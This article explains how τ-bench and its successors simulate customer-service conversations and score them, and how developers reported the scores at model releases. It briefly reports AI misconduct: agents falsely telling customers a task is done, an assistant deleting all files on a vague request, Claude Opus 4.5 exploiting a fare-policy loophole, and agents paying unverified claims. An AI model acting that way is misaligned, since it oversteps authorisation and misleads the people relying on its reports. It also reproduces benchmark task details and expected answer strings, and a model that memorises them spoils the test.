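# How τ-bench and other interactive agent tests are reported when frontier AI models are released

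## Agents, simulated customers and release documents

τ-bench is a test of how well an AI system handles a customer-service conversation. (The τ is the Greek letter tau, short for "tool-agent-user".) The system under test works the service desk of an imaginary airline or online shop. It talks to a customer, looks up records, makes changes in the company's database, and has to keep to a written company policy throughout. A second AI system plays the customer. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released the test in 2024 and has since followed it with τ²-bench and τ³-bench. Developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day, often quote a score from one of the three when they launch a new model.

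Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) argued in *τ-bench* that earlier tests left out dealing with human users and following rules specific to one business, both of which a working agent must be able to do. Both sound close to deference, the habit of leaving a decision to the person or organisation entitled to make it, but how close they are is less obvious.

### Agents and tools

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it uses that text to run other programs and feeds the results back to the model. At a company workshop, Hannah Moran of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, which choose their own steps and tools as they go, from workflows, in which a programmer sets the path in advance. Anthropic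 says agents sometimes return to the human for information or judgement, or pause when something blocks them.

A tool is a program that the model can use. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a tool call is a message the model sends to a program instead of a person. The program runs, its output is added to the conversation as a new message, and the model takes its next turn. In τ-bench's airline domain, one tool searches for direct flights and another fetches a reservation, both without changing the database. Calls to tools that book a flight, cancel one, or send a customer a compensation certificate are write actions, because they change the database. OpenAI asks for extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard or impossible to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

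An agent can tell a customer it has done something when it has not. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. τ-bench bases its score chiefly on this kind of outcome.

### A customer in the loop

Anthropic singles out customer support and programming as particularly promising uses of agents, and the best-known tests for the two work very differently.

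τ-bench is an interactive agent benchmark: the agent must deal with a user while it works with tools. The user is simulated, which means that a language model plays the customer from hidden instructions. In one shop task from Yao and colleagues, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions on sale. If she can only do one of the two, she'll take whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both figures. She is in debt, sad, and doesn't say much. The agent sees none of this and learns it only as far as Mei mentions it. The model playing Mei, for its part, can't see the agent's tool calls. That is roughly the position of a real caller and a real clerk.

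A simulated customer can bring back the same problem as many times as the tester likes, in slightly different words each time. Yao and colleagues use this to check whether an agent behaves consistently. But the simulated customer may play its part badly. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) point out that the model playing the customer controls what the agent learns and when, yet the usual tests grade only the agent. The most common fault they found was that the customer volunteered information before the agent asked, so the agent didn't have to think to ask for it. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) goes further and argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people.

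SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, has no user for the agent to talk to. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent receives a codebase and the text of an issue, which is a report of a fault or missing feature that someone filed on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent edits the files, and the testers then run two sets of checks that it never saw. One set tests whether the edit fixes the issue, and the other tests whether it has broken anything else.

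A test like that is only fair if the issue contains everything the agent needs. Many didn't. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen a sample of the original tasks, and they flagged 38.3% of the issue descriptions as underspecified. One issue complained that a function in a Python library ignored an option called "copy". It was unclear whether this was a bug or intended, and the hidden check demanded one exact warning message, which the library's maintainers had settled on in a discussion closed to the agent. A programmer with that issue on her desk would have asked someone. Since an agent in SWE-bench can't, the builders threw such tasks out, and the maintainers of SWE-bench describe the 500 that remain as solvable from the information given. (In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a research group's page on the benchmark, the test now carries the label "Flawed", so it is a better illustration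 of the design than of what current models can do.)

Tests with a simulated user deliberately include underspecified requests, which the builders of SWE-bench Verified removed as defects. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of agent tests, lists clarifying such requests among the things that these tests emphasise and conventional tool-use tests don't. Asking a question wastes a step on a SWE-bench task, but an agent can do little in τ-bench's airline tasks without asking, because it must obtain the customer's user ID before it can book or change anything.

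Yao and colleagues revised each simulated customer's hidden instructions until only one final result was possible under the policy. Mei Davis's instructions, for example, specify both what she wants and what she will accept instead. The agent has to find out what she has already decided, which is probably easier than helping someone decide.

### Two documents at a release

Most people who see a τ-bench score see it in a launch announcement, the public post with which a developer releases a model. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) is a typical example. It presents results in coding and tool use, names the cloud services that would offer the models, and includes praise from companies that had tried the new Sonnet early. It covers that model's general safety testing in two sentences and the possible misuse of a new feature for operating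 a computer in a few more. The post is for people who might build on the model or pay for access to it, and who want to know fairly quickly whether it is better than the one they have.

A system card is a document about a model's capabilities and safety tests that the developer publishes with the release. It is longer than the launch post and usually has room to explain how the developer ran a test, where the model misbehaved, and what the developer did about it. Its readers are mostly people who study or oversee AI, such as safety researchers, policy staff and specialist journalists, along with the risk teams of large customers. A buyer can compare two models using their launch posts without opening either system card, so where a developer reports a measure matters nearly as much as whether the developer reports it.

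### Four forms of deference

Deference takes four forms that matter for agents, and an airline desk has room for all of them.

- Confirmation is asking for explicit approval before a particular action. A customer wants to move to the evening flight. The agent reads back the new flight, the fare difference and the card it will charge, then waits for a yes.
- Clarification is asking for information the agent lacks about what is wanted. A customer with two trips booked writes "please cancel my trip", and the agent asks which one.
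- Handover is passing a case to a human when the agent may not or cannot settle it. A customer has flown the first leg of a trip and wants to cancel the rest. Under τ-bench's airline policy the agent can't cancel a partly flown trip, so it transfers the customer to a human colleague.
- Scope restraint is doing what the customer or the company authorised and adding nothing to it. A customer asks for one more checked bag. The agent adds the bag and leaves the cabin class alone, even if business class happens to be cheap that day.

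Confirmation and clarification are easy to confuse because both involve asking the customer a question. An agent seeks confirmation when it has selected an action but lacks permission to take it. It seeks clarification when it is still unclear which action the customer means. Sometimes either clarification or restraint would prevent the same accident. In OpenAI's example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The assistant could have asked what the user meant or interpreted the request more narrowly.

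An agent doesn't have to ask about everything, because people can settle some decisions in advance. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a line of always-on agents for which users define what an agent may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes a related change in the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec. Users can now explicitly override the principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions, which was previously fixed. On this view, a user who says "tidy up however you like" has widened what the agent may do, so the agent doesn't overstep by moving files around.

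A model can defer to the user and still raise concerns. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement where instructions run out while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Under a passage of the new edition that Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its own forecast of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. An airline agent may therefore mention that the cheaper flight lands at one in the morning, but the customer still chooses the flight.

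"Entitled" is the harder word in the definition because a service desk has at least two parties with decisions to make, the customer and the company. OpenAI ranks instructions from the business that builds a product on the model above those from the person using it, and its own rules above both. OpenAI also acknowledges that users may not know what the business has instructed and may have different goals from the business. According to Mowshowitz, the ranking is essentially unchanged in the 2026 edition.

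### When the customer and the company disagree

Two other things an agent can do well are easy to mistake for deference.

Policy compliance means following the company's written rules. Some of those rules require the agent to defer. For example, τ-bench's airline policy requires the customer to say yes before the agent changes a booking. Many other rules leave nobody a decision to make, such as the one that gives a silver member flying economy two free checked bags and sets a 50-dollar fee for a third. An agent can also break the policy by deferring too much. It may transfer a customer to a human only when it can't handle the request itself, so an agent that transfers every awkward case is breaking the rules.

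Task completion means handling the customer's request with the right result. Suppose an agent correctly guesses which flight a passenger would prefer and switches her to it without asking. The agent has completed the task, but it has also made a decision that was the passenger's to make. Her new booking is the same as it would have been if the agent had asked.

The three come apart most clearly when a customer wants something that the company doesn't allow. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a passenger who holds a basic economy ticket and wants a different flight. Under the airline's policy, flights on such tickets can't be changed. Nothing in the software prevents the change, though. The policy contains a warning that the booking system doesn't check this rule, so the agent has the power to give the passenger what she wants and has to hold back by itself. In the example it should turn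 the request down and propose cancelling the ticket and booking a new one. (Even that way out is open only to some passengers, for instance those who booked within the past 24 hours.)

When a passenger asks for a flight change that the fare rules forbid, the agent should respect both the airline's right to set those rules and the passenger's right to plan her trip. It can do this by refusing the change, explaining what is still possible and letting her choose. If it changes the flight anyway, it defers to her on something that is the airline's decision. If it cancels and rebooks without asking her, it may follow every fare rule but still takes her decision away from her.

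The policy also has a gap. Basic economy passengers may pay to move to a better cabin, and passengers in better cabins may change flights, so an agent could upgrade a basic economy passenger and then change the flight. It is unclear from the text whether the airline would object, and a human clerk who spotted the gap might check with a supervisor before using it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy for a τ²-bench flight-booking task and failed the task as written, although in Anthropic's view the customer got a better solution.

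A τ-bench score in a launch announcement mixes these things together, which raises three questions. How did developers come to report such scores and choose which versions to report? Does a high score require an agent to leave decisions to people, or mainly to finish tasks within the rules? Developers already measure some forms of deference directly, so what would get those results into the reports that most people read?

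## How τ-bench runs and scores a conversation

An episode is one run of a τ-bench task, from the customer's first message to the last. Mei Davis, the shopper with the water bottle, pet bed and office chair, is a good example because her task requires the agent to change the database and tell her the result of a calculation.

### One episode, step by step

The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Neither the agent nor the simulated customer can look at it directly. The agent works on it through 15 tools, seven of which change the data, for example by cancelling an order or exchanging delivered goods. Each tool is a small Python function, so the same call on the same data always has the same effect. One of the orders is Mei's, which includes a blue steel bottle at $54.04.

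Yao and colleagues also give the agent the shop's policy in the instructions it reads before the first message. The rule that matters most for Mei is that a customer can return or exchange goods from a delivered order only once. She can have the refund on the bottle or the cheaper bed and chair, but not both.

The tools enforce some of the policy. If the agent names a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile, the call fails with an error message. Other rules exist only in the written policy. The airline's booking tool, for instance, accepts any number of paid bags, so the agent has to work out the right number from the passenger's cabin and membership level.

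In the original experiments, GPT-4 played the customers. Before every reply, it received the hidden instructions and the conversation so far. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and Yao and colleagues set it to 1 for the customer and 0 for the agent. Mei therefore words her problem a little differently in each episode, while the agent's replies vary as little as its developer's settings allow.

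A successful episode might go like this:

1. Mei writes that she wants to return the bottle and exchange the bed and the chair for the cheapest versions.
2. The agent finds her account and her order, sees that the shop has delivered it, and looks up the prices of the other beds and chairs.
3. The agent explains that she must choose, and gives her both figures: $54.04 back for the bottle, or $41.64 saved on the exchange.
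4. Mei picks the return, because it saves her more.
5. The agent reads back the details and asks her to confirm. She says yes.
6. The agent calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. The order's status changes to "return requested".
7. The model playing Mei sends a stop marker, which ends the episode.

The agent can take at most 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls. It gets one chance, as a real clerk would, so Yao and colleagues left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and tries again.

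Yao and colleagues treat each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in which the agent learns about the world's hidden state only from the results of its actions. In τ-bench the hidden state consists of the database and the customer, and only the database responds predictably.

### The task reward

When the episode ends, a program computes the task reward:

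r = r_action × r_output

Both factors are either 0 or 1, so the reward is 1 only if both are 1. There is no partial credit.

The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one. The people who wrote the task listed the correct write actions in advance, and for Mei there is only one, returning the bottle for a refund to her credit card. The agent can look up anything in any order and word its messages freely. But if it exchanges the bed and chair instead, or refunds a different card, the databases differ and r_action is 0.

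The second factor, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information that the task requires. For Mei, the program looks for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only one of the figures gets 0 for the episode. So does an agent that tells her she would save "about 42 dollars", although any customer would understand that. The check can also be lenient. An agent that attached the two figures to the wrong options would pass it, although Mei would then probably choose the exchange and the agent would fail on r_action instead. Many requests need no such information, so their score depends only on the database.

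Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 doesn't guarantee a good episode, since an agent could return the bottle without asking Mei to confirm and still receive the full reward.

This scoring is appealing because a program can check whether two databases match, without a judge to decide how well the agent handled Mei, which people reading the same transcript may disagree about. But the task writers have to be careful, because one gap in the hidden instructions can make the comparison unfair. If Mei's instructions didn't settle which payment method she prefers, she might name her credit card in one episode and a gift card in the next, and the program would mark one of them wrong. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each draft and reading the transcript. They ran every retail task more than 40 times this way and checked the ones that the agent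 rarely or never solved. They note that tuning the tasks with one model may have introduced some bias.

### Counting repeated attempts

Because the customer's wording varies, an agent can solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next. An average over many episodes does not show this inconsistency. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task.

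The name is adapted from pass@k, an older measure of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Programmers use it for code, where it makes sense because a model can write ten versions of a function and the programmer can keep one that passes the tests. It doesn't suit customer service, since a shop can't handle Mei's request ten times and keep the best conversation.

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Then the estimates are:

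pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − the average over all tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The first formula gives the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. The second gives 1 minus the share that contain only failures.

Take a single task with 8 attempts and 6 successes.

- pass^1 = 6/8 = 0.75. This is just the success rate, and pass@1 is the same number.
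- pass^4 = C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70, or about 0.21. There are 70 ways to pick four attempts out of eight, and 15 of them avoid both failures.
- pass@4 = 1 − C(2, 4) / C(8, 4) = 1 − 0/70 = 1. With only two failures, any four attempts include at least two successes.

So the same eight conversations give 21% or 100%, depending on whether one asks for an agent that always works or one that sometimes does. (Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32 instead of 0.21. That shortcut comes out too high on average when the number of attempts is small, which is why Yao and colleagues count groups.)

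pass^k also shows how an agent's failures are spread. Imagine two agents that each try two tasks eight times. The first succeeds 6 times on both. The second succeeds 8 times on one task and 4 times on the other. Both have a pass^1 of 0.75. But the first has a pass^4 of 0.21, and the second has 0.51, since it never fails one of its tasks. A business would much rather have the second agent, because it could hand the unreliable kind of request to a human and leave the rest to the machine.

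Repeated attempts cost money, although less than in 2024, when an episode in the retail domain cost about 61 cents, 38 for the agent and 23 for the customer.

### What the first agents got wrong

The best agent in the original experiments, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 44.2% and 34.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 20.0% and 10.8%. These models are long obsolete, but the experiments are still the clearest account of what the test requires.

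GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was below 25%, meaning that it could solve fewer than a quarter of the tasks eight times in a row. That is a bad result for a shop, but it is much higher than the roughly 2% GPT-4o would have scored if it had a 61% chance of solving each task. It must have nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others.

Yao and colleagues examined one GPT-4o run of the 115 retail tasks, in which the agent failed 40. Four failures came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which the researchers then fixed, and the other 36 were the agent's fault.

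In 20 of the 36, the agent chose a suitable kind of action but got the details wrong, or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted to swap a lamp for a dimmer one and preferred a mains adapter to batteries or USB. Only one lamp in the shop matched the request, but the agent offered a different one. The simulated customer agreed to it without checking.

In nine cases the agent took the wrong kind of action, usually because it had missed a rule. In one case, a customer asked to exchange "a couple of items". Under the policy, the agent can use the exchange tool only once per order, so it should collect all the items first. The agent exchanged one item and then couldn't exchange the other. The customer had approved the first exchange but couldn't have known that it would rule out a second.

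In the remaining seven, the agent did only part of the job. One customer wanted the wrong address corrected on all her orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

Most of these failures are careless mistakes and arithmetic errors. Only the nine wrong decisions are mainly about rules, and in those the agent seems to have overlooked the rule more than defied it.

### Taking the policy away

To test more directly how much the rules matter, Yao and colleagues removed the company's policy from the agent's instructions and ran the test again. The agent could still see its tools and talk to the customer.

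| Agent | Domain | With policy | Without policy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Retail | 61.2% | 56.8% | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o | Airline | 33.2% | 10.8% | −22.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Retail | 20.0% | 14.5% | −5.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Airline | 10.8% | 9.6% | −1.2 |

(GPT-4o's airline score starts at 33.2% in this comparison and stands at 35.2% in the main results. The two points don't matter for the argument.)

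Without the policy, GPT-4o kept more than nine tenths of its successes in retail. Yao and colleagues conclude that the retail rules are close to common sense, and that the agents may have been relying on common sense even when they had the policy. GPT-4o lost two thirds of its successes in the airline domain, where the rules include details an agent can't guess, such as how many free bags a silver member gets in economy.

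The 22-point drop is probably an upper limit on what rule-following contributed, because the policy also explains the database and the procedures for each kind of request, and an agent without it loses that information along with the restrictions. GPT-3.5's tiny drop in the airline domain shows only that it was already failing nearly every task. Still, a high retail score from this period is evidence that the agent is competent with tools and customers, but only weak evidence that it follows rules it wouldn't have followed anyway.

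### A customer with a phone in hand

In τ-bench's retail and airline tests, the simulated customer can only talk. That works for a refund but not for technical support, where much of the work is getting the caller to do things. Sierra released τ²-bench on 11 June 2025 to cover this. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls the new setup dual control, in which both the agent and the simulated customer have tools and can change their shared environment.

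The new domain is a telephone company. The agent has 13 tools for the company's customer records. The customer has 30 tools for a simulated mobile phone, half for checking things and half for changing them. A caller may complain that her mobile data doesn't work abroad. The agent can switch on roaming for her line, but it can't see that her phone is in airplane mode, so it has to ask her to check and then to turn it off. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the model playing the customer uses a tool to read the answer from the phone and doesn't need to make one up.

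Barres and colleagues also built the telecom tasks from small parts instead of writing each task by hand. Each part has three pieces of code. The first creates a problem, for example by putting the phone into airplane mode. The second lists the tool calls that solve it. The third, an assertion, checks that some condition holds at the end, for example that the phone has service. A program combines these parts into larger tasks and confirms that the listed solution works and that the problem persists until every step is done. They selected 114 of the 2,285 tasks this produced.

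τ²-bench has five possible criteria for success, and each task uses some subset of them:

- the comparison of the final database with the correct one, as in τ-bench;
- the search for required information in the agent's messages, also as in τ-bench;
- assertions about the final state of the world;
- assertions in ordinary language about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue";
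- a check that every tool call in the listed solution occurred.

In telecom, only the task's assertions about the final state count. If the phone has service at the end, the agent passes, whatever it said during the conversation. This check is narrower than the one for Mei's agent, which fails if it leaves any unexpected change in the database.

Inspect Evals, a library of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the scoring a little differently in its version, *Tau2*. For telecom, it lists correct tool calls as well as the end state. For airline, it adds goals in ordinary language that a second model grades. The totals are still close. With GPT-5 as the agent, Inspect Evals obtained 82.5% in retail, 58.0% in airline and 93.9% in telecom, while Sierra's leaderboard showed 81.6%, 62.5% and 95.8%. A difference of 4 or 5 points between two airline scores may well be luck,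 because there are only 50 airline tasks and a single pass through them has a standard error of about 7 points.

The models of mid-2025 did poorly on telecom tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks but only 34% of telecom tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of telecom tasks. Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a customer, giving the agent a written ticket describing the problem and direct control of the phone. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher in this mode, and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, scored 25 points higher. Because the underlying problems were the same, these gains are a fair estimate of how much working through another person lowered the agents' scores. Both models also did much worse on long tasks than on short ones, even without a customer. With one, they solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions.

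Barres and colleagues also checked the simulated customers, and they found more errors than Yao and colleagues had. Yao and colleagues had read samples of 50 failed airline conversations and attributed only 2 to 4% of the failures to the customer. Barres and colleagues, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer, checked all conversations, failed or not, and found customer errors serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail conversations and 6% of telecom conversations. The two studies used different models and counted different things, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But if 13% of airline conversations really were impossible, even a faultless agent would have scored only about 87% in that domain. Sierra says its audit of the simulated customers found conversations that ended too early and customers with missing constraints, and that it fixed both problems.

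### Banking documents and telephone calls

On 18 March 2026 Sierra released τ³-bench, which adds a banking domain and a voice version of the existing tests. The release also corrected many tasks in the older domains.

Mei's agent is given the whole policy, but an agent in the banking domain has to search for the rules during the conversation. The bank's policy is spread over 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in all (a token is a word or part of a word). *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average task needs information from almost 19 documents. The agent also has to find most of its tools by searching. It starts with 14, and another 51 appear only in the documents, so an agent that never finds the page on disputed payments can't open a dispute.

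In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet full of bank cards asks the agent to freeze them. The rules for one kind of card, together with the customer's recent transactions, require the agent to cancel that card instead of freezing it. In other tasks, the simulated customer follows scripted turns. For example, if the agent freezes three debit cards, the customer may then say that one of them was in a jacket pocket all along.

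Shi and colleagues base the reward for banking tasks on the final state of the database. Inspect Evals' version scores most tasks this way and requires certain actions in the rest. Sierra says success depends on whether the agent opened the dispute or froze the card, not on "how polished or convincing the conversation sounds".

| Domain | Introduced in | Tasks | Who has tools | What decides the score |
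|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | τ-bench, 2024 | 115 | Agent | Final database and required information |
| Airline | τ-bench, 2024 | 50 | Agent | Final database and required information |
| Telecom | τ²-bench, 2025 | 114 | Agent and customer | Listed conditions at the end, such as a working connection |
| Banking | τ³-bench, 2026 | 97 | Agent, sometimes customer | Final database in most tasks |

The best result at release was 25.5%, by GPT-5.2, and no agent had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose to only 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5.

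They also repeated the experiment of removing the rules. Without access to the documents, the agents solved about 2% of the tasks on average, a figure that includes two tasks that test only whether an agent makes things up when it has no information. In the 2024 retail domain, GPT-4o had lost almost nothing when the rules were removed. Part of the difference comes from the hidden tools, because an agent can't use a tool it can't read about. But a banking agent clearly can't rely on common sense alone, so a high score in banking is better evidence that an agent can find and apply a company's rules than a high score in retail is.

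The most common failure pattern that Shi and colleagues describe, at about 23% of failures, was inefficient search and unwarranted assumptions. For example, a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, and the agent assumed she meant credit cards instead of asking her or searching further, although other kinds of account have referral bonuses too. In about 4% of failures, the agent accepted something it should have checked. One customer claimed that the bank had approved all her disputes and asked for the money. Many agents paid her even though they had just read that a dispute was still under review.

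*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the voice version, turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls. The simulated caller can interrupt, cough, talk to someone else in the room and say "mm-hmm" while the agent is speaking. Both sides send and receive sound in each fifth-of-a-second slice of the call, so they can talk at the same time. The database comparison stays the same, but a language model replaces the search for exact strings and judges whether the agent passed on the required information, because an agent may pronounce $54.04 in several ways.

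GPT-5 solved 85% of these tasks by text. The voice agents that Ray and colleagues tested, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, solved 31 to 51% with a clear American voice on a quiet line, and 26 to 38% with accents, noise and interruptions. Many calls went wrong at the start, when the agent misheard a name or an email address and couldn't find the customer's account. Confirmation is also harder by voice. Sierra describes a caller whose "yes" to a cancellation is lost in background noise, so the agent keeps asking.

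## How τ-bench scores spread through launch announcements

Four months after Sierra released τ-bench, Anthropic quoted a score from it in a launch announcement. In August 2025, OpenAI featured τ²-bench prominently in its GPT-5 post for developers, and both companies were still reporting the test in early 2026. By that summer, Anthropic's system cards no longer included it.

### One sentence in October 2024

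Anthropic announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024 and reported its τ-bench results in one sentence, describing the test as "an agentic tool use task". The new model solved 69.2% of the retail tasks, up from 62.6%, and 46.0% of the tasks in airline, which Anthropic described as the more challenging domain, up from 36.0%. Anthropic did not mention in that sentence that the agent talks to a customer or has a company policy to follow.

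The gains were respectable for the time, since the older Sonnet had performed about as well as GPT-4o, the best agent in Yao and colleagues' experiments. But the airline domain has only 50 tasks, so Anthropic's ten-point gain there means five more tasks solved.

Anthropic didn't explain why it chose τ-bench, but it may have wanted to show customers that the model could use tools reliably over a long sequence. In the same post, it launched a feature that let Claude operate a computer and named companies that were trying the feature on jobs with dozens or even hundreds of steps. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the label.

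### Sierra's own publicity

Sierra also promoted the test. In a post from the first half of 2025, it wrote that AI labs and startups had come to rely on τ-bench, citing Anthropic as the main example. Sierra named Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the new top performer and said the best models scored above 80% in retail. It also predicted that labs would race each other on the leaderboard, and that models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 would "likely tout higher" scores.

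The post ends by inviting companies to find out what Sierra can do for them, so some of its claims need discounting. Besides Anthropic, Sierra named only one company that used the test, a startup called Scaled Cognition. Sierra also wrote that Anthropic had announced state-of-the-art τ-bench results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But in the October post, Anthropic compared the model's τ-bench results only with its predecessor's, and its claim to beat every public model was about SWE-bench Verified.

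The timing of τ-bench's releases probably did more to spread the test than Sierra's publicity did. Anthropic had adopted τ-bench before Sierra wrote about the test's influence. Sierra supplied free code that any developer could run and, in June 2025, new tasks on which the best models did badly. A developer with a much better model could then use those tasks to show the improvement.

### GPT-5 and the telecom tasks

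That developer was OpenAI, which published *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) on 7 August, eight weeks after τ²-bench came out. Near the top, OpenAI reports that GPT-5 solved 96.7% of the telecom tasks and describes τ²-bench as "a tool-calling benchmark released just 2 months ago". It attributes the result to "improved tool intelligence", meaning that the model can chain dozens of tool calls, in sequence or in parallel, without losing track of the task.

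Under the heading "Tool calling", OpenAI notes that no model in Sierra's paper had scored above 49% on these tasks. Two months after the paper came out, GPT-5 had nearly solved the test. The result suited a launch post very well because another company had made the test and the published scores to beat were low.

At the end of the post OpenAI prints the scores for all three domains under the heading "Function Calling":

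| Domain | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 62.6% | 60.0% | 41.0% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| Retail | 81.1% | 78.3% | 62.3% | 80.2% | 74.0% |
| Telecom | 96.7% | 74.1% | 35.5% | 58.2% | 34.0% |

Almost all of GPT-5's advantage over o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, is in telecom. In retail it is less than a point ahead, and in airline it is about one task behind. Telecom also separated the three sizes of GPT-5 far better than the other domains did. (GPT-4.1's scores are the same as those Barres and colleagues had published in June, so OpenAI may have copied them from the paper.)

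In the same post, OpenAI promotes GPT-5 as needing less supervision than earlier models, calling it "more proactive at completing ambitious tasks without pausing for your go-ahead". τ-bench's airline policy requires the agent to get such a go-ahead before it changes a booking.

The two claims are compatible. OpenAI's remark is about programming, and its example is a user who asks for a restaurant website. In about three minutes, GPT-5 shares a short plan, installs the software it needs, writes the pages, checks that they build without errors and suggests next steps. Few people would want to approve each of those steps, and a draft website is easy to discard. A model could reasonably work this way and still ask for confirmation when handling an airline customer's request if the airline's policy requires it.

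Someone deciding whether to put GPT-5 on an airline desk would find no measurement in OpenAI's post of how well the model judges when to ask the customer a question. OpenAI writes a good deal about how the model keeps the user informed between tool calls, with plans, updates and recaps, but doesn't discuss when it should ask. The telecom score doesn't measure this either, because it depends only on whether the customer's phone works at the end.

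### Release by release

In November 2025, Anthropic reported such scores in both the launch post and the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The *System Card* (2025) explains that the previous five cards, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Haiku 4.5, had no dedicated capabilities section so that they could focus on safety. The capability results for those models went into the launch posts. Anthropic included capability results in the Opus 4.5 card partly because many capability tests also bear on safety, although it placed the τ²-bench score under capabilities, well before the chapters on agentic safety and alignment.

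Opus 4.5 solved 88.9% of the retail tasks and 98.2% of the telecom tasks. Anthropic also published scores for other models, including its own older ones. Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 71.5% on telecom and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 98.0%, but their retail scores were nearly the same, at 86.8% and 86.2%. OpenAI's scores had likewise gone from mediocre to nearly perfect on telecom between one model and a successor, while hardly changing on retail. Telecom tasks need longer chains of actions, so better persistence may explain the gains, though neither company tested this.

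Tests also spread through comparison tables, because a developer that reports a score for its own model usually wants figures for its rivals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, lists Opus 4.6 at 91.9% in retail and 99.3% in telecom, Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 85.3% and 98.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 82.0% and 98.7%. Anthropic left out the airline domain because the loopholes it had reported were still in the test.

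OpenAI reported τ²-bench telecom results again on 23 April 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that the new model solved 98.0% of the tasks, up from 92.8% for GPT-5.4. But OpenAI now gave the test less prominence, leaving it out of the table of nine results that opened the post. The score appeared later, in a passage on knowledge work and in the detailed tables at the end.

Anthropic dropped the test at some point between February and the end of June. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, has no τ-bench section, and neither does its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July.

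| Model | Date | τ-bench version and scores | What the developer called it | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | 22 October 2024 | τ-bench: retail 69.2%, airline 46.0% | "an agentic tool use task" | Launch announcement |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | τ²-bench: telecom 96.7%, retail 81.1%, airline 62.6% | "tool-calling benchmark"; "Function Calling" | Launch announcement for developers |
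| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | τ²-bench: telecom 98.2%, retail 88.9%, airline 70.1% | Sierra's own description, under capabilities | Both |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | τ²-bench: telecom 99.3%, retail 91.9% | The same | System card |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | τ²-bench: telecom 98.0% | "complex customer-service workflows"; "Tool use" | Launch announcement |
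| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 30 June 2026 | None | – | No section in the system card |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July 2026 | None | – | No section in the system card |

(For Opus 4.5 in the airline domain, Anthropic gives 70.1% in one table and 67.9% in a footnote. On a version of the tasks that it had corrected itself, the model scored 87.8%.)

All of these scores are ordinary success rates. No developer reported pass^k for τ-bench in these documents. Anthropic did report a similar measure for Toolathlon, a set of office and e-commerce tasks. It says Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80.6% of single attempts and solved 73.1% of the tasks three times out of three.

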